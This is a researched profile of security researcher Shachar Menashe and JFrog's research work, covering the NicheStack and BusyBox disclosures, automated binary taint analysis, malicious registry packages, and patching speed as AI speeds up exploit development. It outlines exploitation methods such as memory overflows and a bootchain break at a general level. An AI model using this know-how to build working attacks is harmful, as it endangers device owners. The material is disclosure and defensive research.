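# Shachar Menashe: from device security at Vdoo to vice president of security research at JFrog

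## Career from NorthBit and Magic Leap to JFrog

Shachar Menashe is an Israeli security researcher and the vice president of security research at JFrog, a company that sells software for storing, checking and distributing other companies' software. He runs the division that looks for flaws in widely used programs and for harmful code in public collections of software components that developers download. According to his JFrog biography page, *Shachar Menashe*, he specialises in automated methods of finding such flaws. He joined JFrog in 2021, when it bought Vdoo, an Israeli start-up that examined the software inside connected devices. Before Vdoo, he worked on the operating system of an augmented-reality headset.

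Some terms recur throughout his work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A CVE is the public identifier of a recorded vulnerability, such as CVE-2020-25928. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or uses it. Researchers who find one usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to the vendor and publish it once a fix is ready. A registry is a store where developers download ready-made pieces of software. PyPI is a public registry for the Python language, while JFrog's main product, Artifactory, is a private one that companies run for themselves. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services that go into it.

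### NorthBit and Magic Leap

Nearly everything public about Menashe's early career comes from one-paragraph biographies on JFrog's site and on the speaker pages of security conferences. Speakers normally write these biographies themselves. He holds a BSc in electronics engineering and computer science from Tel Aviv University, but no biography gives the year. Black Hat's *Shachar Menashe* (2024), his speaker page for the security conference in Las Vegas that August, credits him with over 15 years in security research, so he started in 2009 or earlier. NorthBit, the first employer listed on the page, was founded in 2012, so the biographies leave out his first years of work.

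Menashe was a team leader at NorthBit, a research firm in Herzliya. Gil Dabah and Ariel Shiftan founded the firm, which had 15 employees when Magic Leap bought it, according to a NoCamels (2016) report of 14 April. GamesIndustry.biz's *Magic Leap acquires NorthBit* lists its specialties as computer forensics, making software use processors and memory more efficiently, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). A month before the sale, NorthBit had drawn attention with a working attack on Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. NoCamels reported that over 95% of Android devices were at risk, while GamesIndustry.biz limited the risk to phones running older versions of Android. Menashe's biographies list no role for him in that work.

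Magic Leap, a Florida company, was then developing a headset that lays computer-generated images over the wearer's view of the room. It acquired NorthBit to strengthen its software research and improve its security standards, according to SC Media's *Magic Leap acquires NorthBit*. It put Menashe in charge of low-level security for the headset's operating system, Lumin OS. Magic Leap built Lumin OS on the Linux kernel and the open-source version of Android and released it on 8 August 2018, according to VR & AR Wiki's *Lumin OS*.

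"Low-level" refers to the layers underneath the apps. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, hardware and what every other program may do. The bootloader runs first, starting the device and loading the kernel. On a secured device, it checks a digital signature before loading the kernel, so that an altered one will not run. Whoever controls either layer can control everything above it. Menashe's biographies list custom "mitigations" for both layers among his work. Mitigations are changes that make a vulnerability harder to exploit, even if nobody has found it yet.

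The Black Hat page adds that this work led to a successful release of an operating system "which has remained unhacked to this day". HITB's *Shachar Menashe*, a speaker page from a 2021 security conference, uses the same wording. Neither page cites an audit or a test, and a lack of published attacks can mean that the defences were good or that few people tried to break them.

In 2024, Elise Amber Katze tried to break into a Magic Leap One, the headset that ran Lumin OS. She described how she did it in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress on 29 December 2025, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025). A friend had told her that Magic Leap was switching off the servers that each headset needs for activation, which would turn working devices into waste. She began with Fastboot, the bootloader function that accepts commands and system files over USB. Magic Leap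 had adapted it from code published by NVIDIA, the maker of the headset's Tegra X2 chip. Katze found an error in how NVIDIA's version unpacks one kind of disk image, and she exploited it blindly on Magic Leap's modified version. A second error, in how the bootloader loads the file that describes the hardware to the kernel, gave her lasting control of the device.

Katze then used fault injection (disturbing a chip at the right moment so that it misbehaves) to read out the BootROM of a Tegra X2 development board. The BootROM is the first code the chip runs, and the manufacturer builds it into the silicon. It contained a vulnerability in the USB recovery mode that affects every Tegra X2 and that no update can repair. The same attack works on Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

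The "unhacked" claim is therefore out of date, at least for the headset as a whole. How far the break counts against Menashe's team is harder to judge. The BootROM was NVIDIA's, and Magic Leap could not have changed it. The unpacking error was also in NVIDIA's code, but Magic Leap shipped that code in the layer for which Menashe's biographies mention special protections, and those did not stop Katze. However, Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) pointed out that her attack requires physical access to the headset's USB port, so owners can use it to unlock their headsets but it does not allow a remote takeover.

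The claim may also have been accurate when Black Hat published it in August 2024, since Katze had only begun her work in the middle of that year. The shorter biography on JFrog's site omitted it by May 2025, seven months before her talk. Magic Leap ended updates for the headset on 31 December 2024, so it is unlikely to fix the bootloader.

### Vdoo and its sale to JFrog

Menashe went from Magic Leap to Vdoo, where, according to Black Hat, he served as vice president of security. No biography gives the year he joined. The Black Hat page ties his Magic Leap work to the release of the operating system, which came in August 2018, and a patent application shows him at Vdoo by 20 November 2020, so he probably joined between those dates. The patent, *Extracting code patches from binary code for fuzz testing* (Menashe, Khivrich and Karas, 2023), describes a way to prepare compiled programs for fuzzing,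 in which a tester feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see where it fails.

Asaf Karas, one of the co-inventors, was Vdoo's chief technology officer. He had founded the company in 2017 with Netanel Davidi and Uri Alter, according to Globes' *JFrog buys Israeli security startup Vdoo for $300m*. Davidi, the chief executive, had previously founded Cyvera, a security company that Palo Alto Networks acquired in 2014, according to his University of Haifa profile. By mid-2021 Vdoo employed over 90 people and had raised $70 million from investors that included Dell's venture arm and Verizon.

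Vdoo sold an automated service that examined firmware, the software built into a device. The system searched for known vulnerabilities, zero-days and unsafe settings, and told the customer how to fix the ones that put the product at real risk. In a sales brochure, *Comprehensive Security Throughout the Product Lifecycle*, Vdoo promised to do this without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. This was useful because device makers often use components from suppliers and receive only the compiled code. Vdoo offered the service to both makers and buyers of devices. It also had a product that ran on the device and blocked attacks as they happened.

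JFrog had a related problem, because its customers keep finished packages in Artifactory, mostly in compiled form. It already sold a scanner, Xray, that looks for vulnerabilities in them. On 29 June 2021 JFrog (2021) announced an agreement to buy Vdoo for about $300 million. The purchase would extend JFrog's reach from the developer's machine to the device that runs the software, and add what JFrog called applicability scanning. A plain scanner reports every component with a known vulnerability, but a product may include a flawed component and never run the flawed part, or run it with settings that make an attack impossible. Applicability scanning tries to identify which vulnerabilities matter in a given product, so that a security team can spend its time on those.

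On the day of the Vdoo purchase, JFrog's chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, spoke of offering a "binary-focused solution", meaning one focused on compiled software. The company planned to add Vdoo's data to Xray in 2021 and to integrate the rest of the technology in 2022. It also said it would triple its team of security experts, counting marketing and sales staff as well as engineers. JFrog seems to have carried out at least one of these plans. A later post under Menashe's name describes his team testing a new Xray feature, "Contextual Analysis", on popular software images from Docker Hub, a public registry, and reporting that 78% of the common CVEs in them were not exploitable.

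JFrog could afford the price. It had raised $428 million on Nasdaq nine months earlier and held $606 million in cash at the end of March 2021, according to Globes. The deal closed on 19 July 2021, when JFrog (2021) reported paying about $210 million in cash and 1,934,198 of its own shares.

According to his Black Hat biography, Menashe joined JFrog "through the Vdoo acquisition in June 2021". The companies only signed and announced the agreement that month, and Vdoo remained a separate company until the deal closed three weeks later, on 19 July. The biography evidently uses the announcement date. If Menashe joined through the acquisition, he became part of JFrog when it closed.

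### Research at JFrog

Menashe went from vice president at a company of about 90 people to senior director of security research at a much larger one. The HITB page lists him with that title in 2021. He presented *Automated 0-Day Discovery in Binaries* to the Israeli chapter of OWASP, a software security non-profit. His case study was INFRA:HALT, a set of vulnerabilities in network software for embedded devices. He was still senior director in August 2024, when he spoke at Black Hat about the security of machine-learning platforms.

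Menashe became vice president a few months later, and the new title came into public use between early November and early December 2024. JFrog published a report on vulnerabilities in machine-learning software on 4 November, and SiliconANGLE's *JFrog report highlights critical security flaws in machine learning platforms* (2024) covered it the same day. *Inside the Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Vulnerabilities*, an undated Enterprise Security Tech article on that report, quotes Menashe as senior director. *Researchers Uncover Flaws in Popular Open-Source Machine Learning Frameworks* (Lakshmanan, 2024), an article of 6 December on the second part of the research, quotes him as "VP of Security Research". The formal appointment could be somewhat older, because a press office may keep using an old title for a while.

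After that, he rarely published under his own name. JFrog's list of his ten latest posts shows nothing between the machine-learning research of late 2024 and two articles from autumn 2026, both about how quickly companies must now patch their software. The page gives no reason for the gap, though a manager's duties would explain it.

Researchers in the division he leads look for new vulnerabilities in open-source projects and report them to the maintainers. They also watch public registries for malicious packages, which are published or altered to harm whoever installs them. Less visibly, they study CVEs that other people have already published. According to JFrog's product documentation, modern software can contain hundreds or thousands of CVEs, too many to fix one by one. Security teams usually rank them by CVSS, a standard severity score, but its formula uses fixed weights and doesn't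 account for how likely an attack is in practice. The advisories that accompany CVEs also often omit the detailed conditions under which an attack works. JFrog's researchers try to supply this missing information to customers as part of the company's product.

JFrog is also a CVE Numbering Authority, authorised to assign CVE identifiers to newly discovered vulnerabilities. It publishes advisories on flaws in its own Artifactory as well.

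Jonathan Sar Shalom has led the threat research team since at least July 2024. According to JFrog's *Jonathan Sar Shalom*, he has more than 13 years of experience in security, with a background in reverse engineering and malware analysis, and his team works on vulnerability analysis, threat intelligence (the study of attackers' current activity and tools) and automated threat detection. Tamir Friedman, one of the researchers, takes apart large open-source codebases to analyse and document zero-days and other serious flaws, according to JFrog's *Tamir Friedman*. The biographies of Menashe and Sar Shalom do not give the size of the division or name the heads of its other teams. JFrog as a whole has about 1,800 employees and had revenues of $531.8 million in 2025, according to the company profile and headlines on its Business Wire page.

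## Automated search for flaws in embedded devices

The firmware that Vdoo examined is hard to check for several reasons besides missing source code. The same old component can be in products from many vendors, often without appearing on any parts list. Dos Santos, Menashe and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Automated 0-day discovery in 2021* that shared network software is attractive to attackers because it is old, faces the network, often runs with high privileges and stays in use for years after someone finds a flaw. According to Feng (2025), in *Fuzzing Techniques for Automated Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, repairing a device after sale is often difficult, expensive or impossible, and ordinary fuzzing works poorly on firmware.

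Vdoo became known for its research on cameras. Throughout 2018 it examined leading connected products in a programme called Project Vizavis, according to PortSwigger's *IoT vendors must lead the charge when it comes to security* (2018). On 6 June, Peles announced flaws in *Major Vulnerabilities in Foscam IP Cameras* (2018) that together let an attacker run commands over the network with full administrator rights. Arsene counted three flaws and 55 vulnerable devices on Vdoo's list in *Vulnerabilities in Foscam IP Cameras Enable Root and Remote Control* (2018).

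Thirteen days later, Vdoo's *Significant Vulnerabilities in Axis IP Cameras* (2018) described seven flaws in 390 models. An attacker needed only three of them to take over a camera without logging in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Reveal Bugs in Hundreds of IP Cameras*, the attacker could then freeze the video, turn off motion detection or use the camera to get into the rest of the network. Vdoo knew of no attacks that had used the Axis flaws, and both makers had new firmware ready before Vdoo published its findings.

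Peles signed both announcements, and no source connects Menashe with the camera research. He probably joined Vdoo after it appeared.

### INFRA:HALT

The best documented disclosure that bears his name is INFRA:HALT, a set of 14 vulnerabilities in NicheStack. The network security company Forescout and JFrog published it in August 2021. NicheStack is a TCP/IP stack, the software a device uses to communicate over a network. InterNiche Technologies wrote it in the 1990s, and HCC Embedded bought it in 2016. Chip makers such as STMicroelectronics and Microchip distributed their own versions, which helped it spread into industrial equipment.

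*INFRA:HALT*, a joint report by JFrog and Forescout, has seven authors: Menashe, Asaf Karas and Denys Vozniuk from JFrog, and Daniel dos Santos, Stanislav Dashevskyi, Amine Amri and Jos Wetzels from Forescout. Forescout had already studied other TCP/IP stacks and knew which mistakes recur in them. JFrog contributed the automated analysis it had acquired with Vdoo. The report does not identify who found which flaw. Much of the work predates the acquisition, since the researchers first contacted HCC on 22 September 2020. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, still credits Karas and Menashe as "from VDOO" in *HCC Embedded InterNiche TCP/IP stack, NicheLite (Update B)* (2021).

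Two of the flaws are critical. CVE-2020-25928, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, is in the DNS client, which looks up internet addresses by name. CVE-2021-31226, rated 9.1, is in the built-in web server. In both cases, NicheStack copies incoming data without checking that it fits into the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use the overflow to run code on the device. Three other flaws come from numbers that an attacker can predict and use to forge network traffic. Most of the remaining nine let an attacker crash or freeze the device. Every version before 4.3 is vulnerable, including the smaller NicheLite, and HCC advises upgrading to 4.3.

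In Forescout's laboratory, the team used the DNS flaw to take over a development board running a public demo of NicheStack without the usual mitigations. From that board, they used a separate zero-day in a controller to crash it while it ran an industrial fan. The authors say that embedded systems still commonly lack such mitigations, which would have made the attack much harder.

The number of devices at risk is uncertain. On 8 March 2021 the researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, and found more than 6,400 devices running NicheStack. That search misses devices on closed networks, where industrial controllers should be, and does not establish which version a device runs. Forescout's records of its customers' networks contained over 2,500 devices from 21 vendors.

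The researchers also identified nearly 200 vendors as possibly affected, a figure close to the number of customers on an old InterNiche web page, and warned that not all of them would be vulnerable. JFrog's *INFRA:HALT 14 New Security Vulnerabilities Found in NicheStack* left out that warning and reported "usage among ~200 device vendors". It also gave Siemens' S7 controllers, the market leaders, as an example of where the stack is used. But according to Siemens' *Vulnerabilities in Interniche TCP/IP Stack ("INFRA:HALT")* (2021), the flaws do not affect the S7 line. Readers of the JFrog post could therefore easily have overestimated the danger to S7 controllers, though the controllers may still contain InterNiche code.

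### Tracing untrusted data through compiled code

The researchers had the source code of NicheStack version 3, which a website had exposed, and a compiled demo of version 4.0.1. They read and fuzzed the source and found almost every type of mistake that Forescout knew from other stacks. Reading and fuzzing took a lot of work and could still have missed flaws, so JFrog also ran its automated analysis on the compiled demo.

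The analysis looks for a path by which data from outside reaches an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls the data. Researchers call the entry point a source and the dangerous operation a sink. In their slides for the Hack In The Box conference in Singapore, dos Santos and colleagues explained how the search works:

1. Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool, translates the machine code into an intermediate language called P-Code. The same analysis then works for different processors.
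2. The system marks possible sources. Functions that receive network traffic are obvious ones. For others it relies on clues, such as nearby text that belongs to a known protocol, and more clues mean a higher confidence score.
3. It marks the sinks, for example an instruction to copy a block of memory or to run a system command.
4. It follows the data from sources towards sinks. Ghidra by itself does this only within a single function, so JFrog's team extended the tracing from one function to the next.
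5. It discards paths on which the program makes the data safe, for instance by rejecting text that is too long.

Steps 2 and 3 require the system to recognise standard functions, but compiled firmware often lacks their names. JFrog therefore ran each unknown function in an emulator with test inputs, a technique the team called "function divination". If a function returns 5 for "Hello" and the correct length for other words, it probably measures the length of a text.

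Some safety checks in step 5 are too unusual for a fixed list, so the system analyzes them with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It collects the conditions that the code places on the input and calculates whether any harmful value could meet all of them. This needs so much computing power that the team applied it only to stretches of code that the earlier steps had picked out.

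One of the web server flaws illustrates how the steps work together. A web request can state the length of its content, which NicheStack converts from text to a number and stores with other details of the request. The analysis marked this conversion as a source because programs mostly use such conversions on outside input and the surrounding text belonged to the web protocol. It then followed the number through several functions to a memory copy whose size is derived from that number.

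NicheStack checks the length before copying, but the check allows for negative numbers and the copy operation does not. A negative length therefore passes the check, and the copy operation treats it as a very large positive number, which crashes the device. The system reported a faulty comparison, whereas it would have reported an overflow if there had been no check and nothing if the check had been correct.

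Dos Santos and colleagues call this flaw CVE-2021-31228 in their worked example, both in the slides and in the report. But their tables and CISA give that number to a DNS flaw and list the web server flaw as CVE-2021-31227. The example was also easier than much real firmware would be. They acknowledge in a footnote that the demo still contained its function names, so the system could identify the conversion without guessing.

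### What people still had to do

Someone still has to establish whether an attacker can reach a reported path on a real product and what damage would follow, so the team wrote working attacks for the two critical flaws. The team credits automation with "many" of the 14 flaws but gives neither a count nor a false-alarm rate. HITB announced in *Automated 0-day Discovery in 2021* (2021) that the talk would show how data-flow analysis had identified a DNS overflow. According to the slides, however, the researchers found the critical DNS flaw by hand, from a pattern they knew from earlier work. The automated search found the critical web server flaw.

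Academic researchers outside Vdoo tested the same basic idea on a wider range of products. Their tool, Karonte, follows untrusted data between the separate programs in a device. It found 46 zero-days in 53 firmware samples, according to InfoconDB's *Identifying Multi-Binary Vulnerabilities in Embedded Firmware at Scale*. The INFRA:HALT evidence, by contrast, comes from a single piece of software that its researchers already expected to be weak.

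This kind of search also misses some flaws. The three NicheStack flaws that come from predictable numbers don't involve outside data reaching a dangerous operation, so finding them takes a different check or a person who knows how the protocol should work. The speakers concluded that automation finds simple flaws much faster, while manual work remains useful for complex ones.

At the 2022 Intent Summit, a security conference, Menashe explained why it is worth searching embedded devices for simple flaws. In the recording, JFrog's *Embedded Security Research Panel @ Intent Summit* (2023), he said that the same tools would probably flood a researcher with false positives on Android or the core of Windows. They work better on devices, where developers use low-level languages such as C and write their own versions of functions that well-tested libraries already offer. He also recommended automating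 two easier jobs: listing the CVEs in a device's components and finding unsafe settings such as default passwords. He said free tools exist for both, but not all device makers use them.

Asked by an audience member which vulnerability he saw most often, Menashe, whose team had scanned tens of thousands of firmware images, ranked missing mitigations first. He said that "99.9" per cent of devices lacked basic ones, an offhand figure rather than a published measurement. He ranked default passwords second and command injection third. In command injection, a device runs part of an attacker's input as a system command. His favourite flaw is a variant in which the developer filters out dangerous characters, but the attacker can still add an option that makes a program such as git run code. An automated check that accepts the filter as sufficient would miss this flaw.

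Menashe's other large device disclosure of 2021 relied more on fuzzing. In November, JFrog and the industrial security company Claroty disclosed 14 flaws in BusyBox, which packs many standard Unix tools into one small program for Linux devices. Menashe worked on the research with Vera Mens, Uri Katz, Tal Keren and Sharon Brizinov of Claroty, according to Threatpost's *Multiple BusyBox Security Bugs Threaten Embedded Linux Devices*.

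The researchers reviewed the source code and ran hundreds of fuzzing processes for a few days. The fuzzing produced tens of thousands of crashes. Software grouped crashes that probably had the same cause, and people then investigated each distinct one, as JFrog's *Unboxing BusyBox* describes. Of more than 10,000 firmware images in JFrog's database, 40% contained an affected tool. JFrog still did not consider the threat critical, because an attacker must first get crafted input to one of these tools, and most of the flaws would then only crash it.

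### Why a fix may not reach the device

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, and CISA both published advisories on NicheStack. CERT/CC attributed most of the 14 flaws to poor memory management and confirmed that a remote attacker without a password could crash a device or, in some cases, run code on it. The severity depends on how each manufacturer built the stack into its product. CISA knew of no public exploits targeting the flaws.

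HCC took 17 days to reply to the researchers' first message, and they needed weeks more to convince the company that the problems were real. HCC then postponed its patches from January 2021 to March and again to May. The researchers published their findings more than nine months after first contact, while the industry's usual limit is 90 days.

Even after HCC had repaired NicheStack, a device maker still had to learn that it used the software, request the patch and build new firmware, which the device's owner then had to install. CERT/CC found that informal relationships between suppliers and the lack of component lists made it harder to reach the companies concerned. Some vendors asked the researchers to help identify which of their own products contained vulnerable network software. Forescout released a free tool that detects such software from how a device answers unusual network messages.

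Siemens' *SSA-789208* (2021) listed five low-voltage products that used the stack, including communication modules for electrical equipment, with up to four of the 14 flaws each. Siemens released an update for one version of an expansion module only in January 2022, five months after the disclosure, and planned no fix for an older version.

In December 2025, Siemens warned of another vulnerability in the InterNiche stack, CVE-2025-40820, and planned no fix for most of the affected products. Researchers from Zhongguancun Laboratory and Tsinghua University had reported it, according to CISA. The stack doesn't properly check the sequence numbers of network messages, a mistake in implementing the protocol that a search for dangerous data paths could easily miss.

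BusyBox's developers fixed the 14 flaws in August 2021, in version 1.34.0. In an April 2026 update, JFrog noted that the Linux company SUSE had still been issuing patches for them a month earlier, and took this as confirmation that embedded devices "remain widely unpatched". SUSE is best known for server software, so its patches are weak evidence about cameras and controllers, though JFrog's claim may well be true.

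## Monitoring open-source packages and patching faster

Software in public registries is easier to examine than firmware, because anyone can download it. In most registries, anyone can also upload software without prior review, and attackers use this to spread malicious packages. Menashe's division watches several registries, including PyPI, npm (the main registry for JavaScript) and Docker Hub, which distributes containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run).

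Software collects new packages and containers and scans them for suspicious features, such as code that runs during installation and sends passwords to an unknown server. A researcher checks what the scanner flags, the team reports confirmed cases to the registry, and JFrog publishes an account. In a 2021 case, according to JFrog's account on OpsMatters, PyPI promptly removed 11 packages the team had reported. Other packages the team disclosed earlier that year had been downloaded about 30,000 times. The public account matters too, because removing a package stops new downloads but doesn't help people who have already installed it.

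Each stage lets some attacks through. Scanners work best on malware that resembles earlier malware. Human review protects developers from false accusations, but it takes time, and attackers now publish packages in bulk. According to SecuritySenses, JFrog counted 621 more malicious packages in the November 2025 wave of Shai-Hulud, a campaign against npm and other registries.

An attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, shows how little time there can be to respond. A group known as TeamPCP stole the maintainer's PyPI credentials and uploaded two altered versions. According to Cloudsmith, a competitor of JFrog, these passed the standard integrity checks because the credentials were genuine. PyPI quarantined them after about three hours. The discovery was partly luck, because a bug in the malware had crashed a researcher's machine. The source code on GitHub stayed clean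 throughout, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* pointed out, so checking only the source would not have revealed the attack.

### Fake repositories on Docker Hub

In a post on 30 April 2024, JFrog reported that attackers had planted millions of repositories on Docker Hub that held no container. It was JFrog's largest registry case by number of items. Plushcap, which indexes company blogs, lists Andrey Polkovnichenko as the author, and the post also appears on Menashe's author page.

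A Docker Hub repository normally holds a container and a page of documentation. The attackers uploaded only the page and filled it with links. Of roughly 15 million public repositories, the team counted about 4.6 million without a container and tied some 2.8 million of those to three campaigns. One advertised pirated software and game cheats, and its links led to malware. Another offered free e-books and then asked for card details. The third, whose purpose remained unclear, created a modest number of repositories every day, mostly one per account, with largely harmless text.

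A scanner that opens containers and looks for harmful code would have missed all of this, since there were no containers to open. The timing of the uploads revealed the two larger campaigns. Developers publish mostly on working days and at a fairly steady rate, whereas these repositories arrived in bursts in 2021 and 2023.

JFrog reported 3.2 million suspect repositories to Docker, which removed them before the findings were published. That figure is a count of pages, and nobody established how many people followed the links or lost money. Some of the pages had been online for three years, so what JFrog calls "continuous monitoring" did not detect them early.

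### A GitHub token in a compiled file

In the second case, in late June 2024, the team found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a public container on Docker Hub. The token belonged to an administrator of PyPI, the registry from which most Python developers download packages. It gave administrator access to the GitHub repositories of the Python language, PyPI and the Python Software Foundation. Anyone who held it could have tried to insert malicious code into Python itself or into PyPI.

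The administrator had put the token into a source file for convenience during local work and later removed it. But Python saves a compiled copy of each file a program imports so that the program starts faster next time. Python had made such a copy while the token was in the source, and the copy still contained the token. The administrator then built the container from a folder that held both the clean source file and the old compiled copy.

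Many tools that search for leaked passwords read only text files, so in this container they would have scanned only the clean version. JFrog's scanner also searched compiled files, a much simpler approach than the related firmware analysis that came from Vdoo. GitHub tokens start with a recognisable prefix, and the compiled copy stored the token unchanged, so the scanner could find it without analysing the program. The same method would probably miss an encrypted token or an ordinary password, which has no fixed format.

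PyPI revoked the token 17 minutes after JFrog's report, and its administrators found no sign of misuse. But the token dated from March 2023 or earlier, and GitHub's security logs went back only 90 days. JFrog published the case on 8 July. In the post's title, JFrog credits "binary secret scanning" with helping to stop what "might have been" the worst imaginable attack of its kind. The post is on Menashe's JFrog author page, but JFrog credits the discovery to the whole team. The title advertises a kind of scanning that JFrog offers, but the access was real, and "might have been" is a fair description.

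### Judging a publicised flaw

Menashe also wrote explainers on flaws that other people had found. They mainly help security teams decide whether a flaw affects them. JFrog's researchers record the conditions an attack needs, such as particular versions, settings or processor types. Two famous cases from 2024 show why these conditions matter.

On 29 March 2024 a developer reported a backdoor in XZ, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The backdoor gave its maker access through SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Only versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained it, and few stable Linux releases had adopted them. The malicious code also required a certain type of processor, and only someone with the attacker's secret key could use it. Most organisations could therefore confirm they were unaffected by checking a version number, but the few with an affected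 machine had an emergency. Menashe's explainer was updated on 1 and 7 April as other researchers worked out what the hidden code did.

The alarm over CUPS, the printing system on most Linux computers, came before the details. On 23 September 2024 the researcher Simone Margaritelli announced a flaw with a severity of 9.9 out of 10 that affected almost all Linux distributions and could be exploited without a password. He planned to publish the details a week later but did so sooner because of a suspected leak. The flaw was less dangerous than the announcement suggested. An attacker could make a computer add a fake printer, but the attacker's command ran only if someone printed to it, and the printer-discovery service had to be switched on and reachable over the network.

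In 2025 Menashe accused the organisations that assign severity scores of repeatedly inflating them and causing "an unnecessary level of panic", Enterprise Security Tech reported. His team disputed many of the "critical" ratings it reassessed that year, according to JFrog's *Security Research*. He argued that teams that chase harmless flaws have less time for their other work.

### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

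A year later, Menashe warned in *The New Rules of Patching* that companies fix the dangerous flaws too slowly. It appeared around October 2026, judging by its place on JFrog's blog. When a vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not yet updated. Finding the flaw this way used to take a skilled person days or weeks. According to Menashe, attackers now use advanced AI models to do it within hours, faster than human security teams can install the update.

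He proposes that vendors tier sensitive fixes, handling the most dangerous ones differently from routine ones. This puts part of the burden on the companies that write software, whereas most advice on patching is addressed to their customers.

Good independent evidence supports the premise. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but had not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Users could not have installed those fixes in time, so the result supports Menashe's focus on vendors. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream described a real attacker who built a working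 exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

But attackers may not need to see the fix. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could reconstruct an attack before any patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, took this as evidence that a rumour of a flaw is enough to build an attack. This is a particular problem for open-source projects, whose developers often discuss and repair flaws in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, now protect less than they did and that projects must release fixes faster.

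Two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, followed this pattern in October 2026. Researchers had reported them in August. *Speeding Up Patching* (Kelley, 2026) recounts that someone leaked both on 20 October and that patches came out the next day. Attempts to exploit them began about 12 hours after the leak, though none managed to run code on a victim's machine. Amazon had already detected one attempt on the 17th, which more careful handling of the patch would not have prevented.

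Attacks that begin before a patch exists may not be unusual. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, puts the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days. The figure is negative because attackers often strike before the patch is released. Many flaws are still exploited only afterward, though. When attackers strike first, faster patching shortens the damage but cannot prevent the initial attacks.

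### Fast fixes and quiet fixes

A vendor could deliver urgent fixes faster than the rest of its fixes. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, an article from Google's Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) describes the steps that take time. A vendor must confirm the report, write and test a fix, sometimes wait for a partner such as a mobile carrier to approve it, and deliver it. The user may then have to restart the device. Several large vendors have a separate system that gets a small number of urgent fixes to users much faster, and Silvanovich urges others to plan one before they need it.

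Such a system works only if few fixes go through it, so somebody has to choose them carefully. Patching in haste is also risky. According to Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, a growing share of patches later prove incomplete or open to bypass. Attackers can learn from an incomplete patch where the weak spot is and exploit the part that is still open.

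A vendor could also vary how much it discloses about each fix, releasing the most sensitive ones with little or no explanation. Security researchers have objected to this for years. Rapid7 argued in *The hidden harm of silent patches* (2022) that silence helps determined attackers and harms defenders. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don’t Stop Attackers* argues that this is still true because a patch changes the program, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions. A defender who sees only a vague changelog note has no reason to prioritize the update.

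Menashe's premise strengthens this objection. If AI can work out a flaw from the changed code, leaving out the explanation hinders attackers little, while defenders still need it unless the update installs itself. Briefly delaying the technical details, with a clear warning to update at once, would avoid most of the problem. Tiering by speed seems the better use of his idea.

### The attacks on Artifactory

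JFrog had to patch its main product, Artifactory, in a hurry twice that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it during a security evaluation. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog updated its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade to version 7.161.

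Two days is quick, but OpenAI had found the flaws and was working directly with JFrog's security team. An ordinary customer has to notice the advisory, test the new version and schedule the installation. JFrog acknowledged that updates take more effort on copies that customers run themselves. The statement does not mention Menashe.

The next case, CVE-2026-82329, involved ordinary customers. According to JFrog's list of advisories, it is a critical flaw that can let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator access. JFrog released fixes on 28 August. Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that attacks had been reported by 1 September. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities a day later.

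Six release lines needed the fix, including every version of 7.161 before 7.161.20, according to *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre. Customers who had upgraded to an early 7.161 release in July therefore had to upgrade again. Zahid, an expert quoted in SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, warned them to check the exact version, because updating in late August did not prove they were safe. Installing the patch does not necessarily remove an intruder. Attackers had been creating administrator tokens for themselves, so Zahid also advised looking for tokens that nobody could explain.

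By mid-September, attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws whose patches had been available for weeks. In *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, Smith (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz said customers were slow to install the patches.

The attack came four days after the fix, which is consistent with Menashe's warning, but the timing alone cannot establish whether the attackers worked from the patch or used AI. JFrog gave the flaw a CVE and published an advisory rather than trying to fix it silently. No source connects Menashe with the handling of this case either.

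### The race to remediation

His second article, *The Race to Remediation*, comes closer to the subject of slow customers. He published it after the PHP leak of 20 October, when the press had begun to speak of a "Black October". Menashe lists four kinds of incident from a single week: a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites) failed, the PHP flaws came out after a broken embargo, attackers compromised a popular AI gateway, and developer platforms reported thefts of customers' secrets. He concludes that companies need to be able to repair the damage quickly as well as have threat intelligence.

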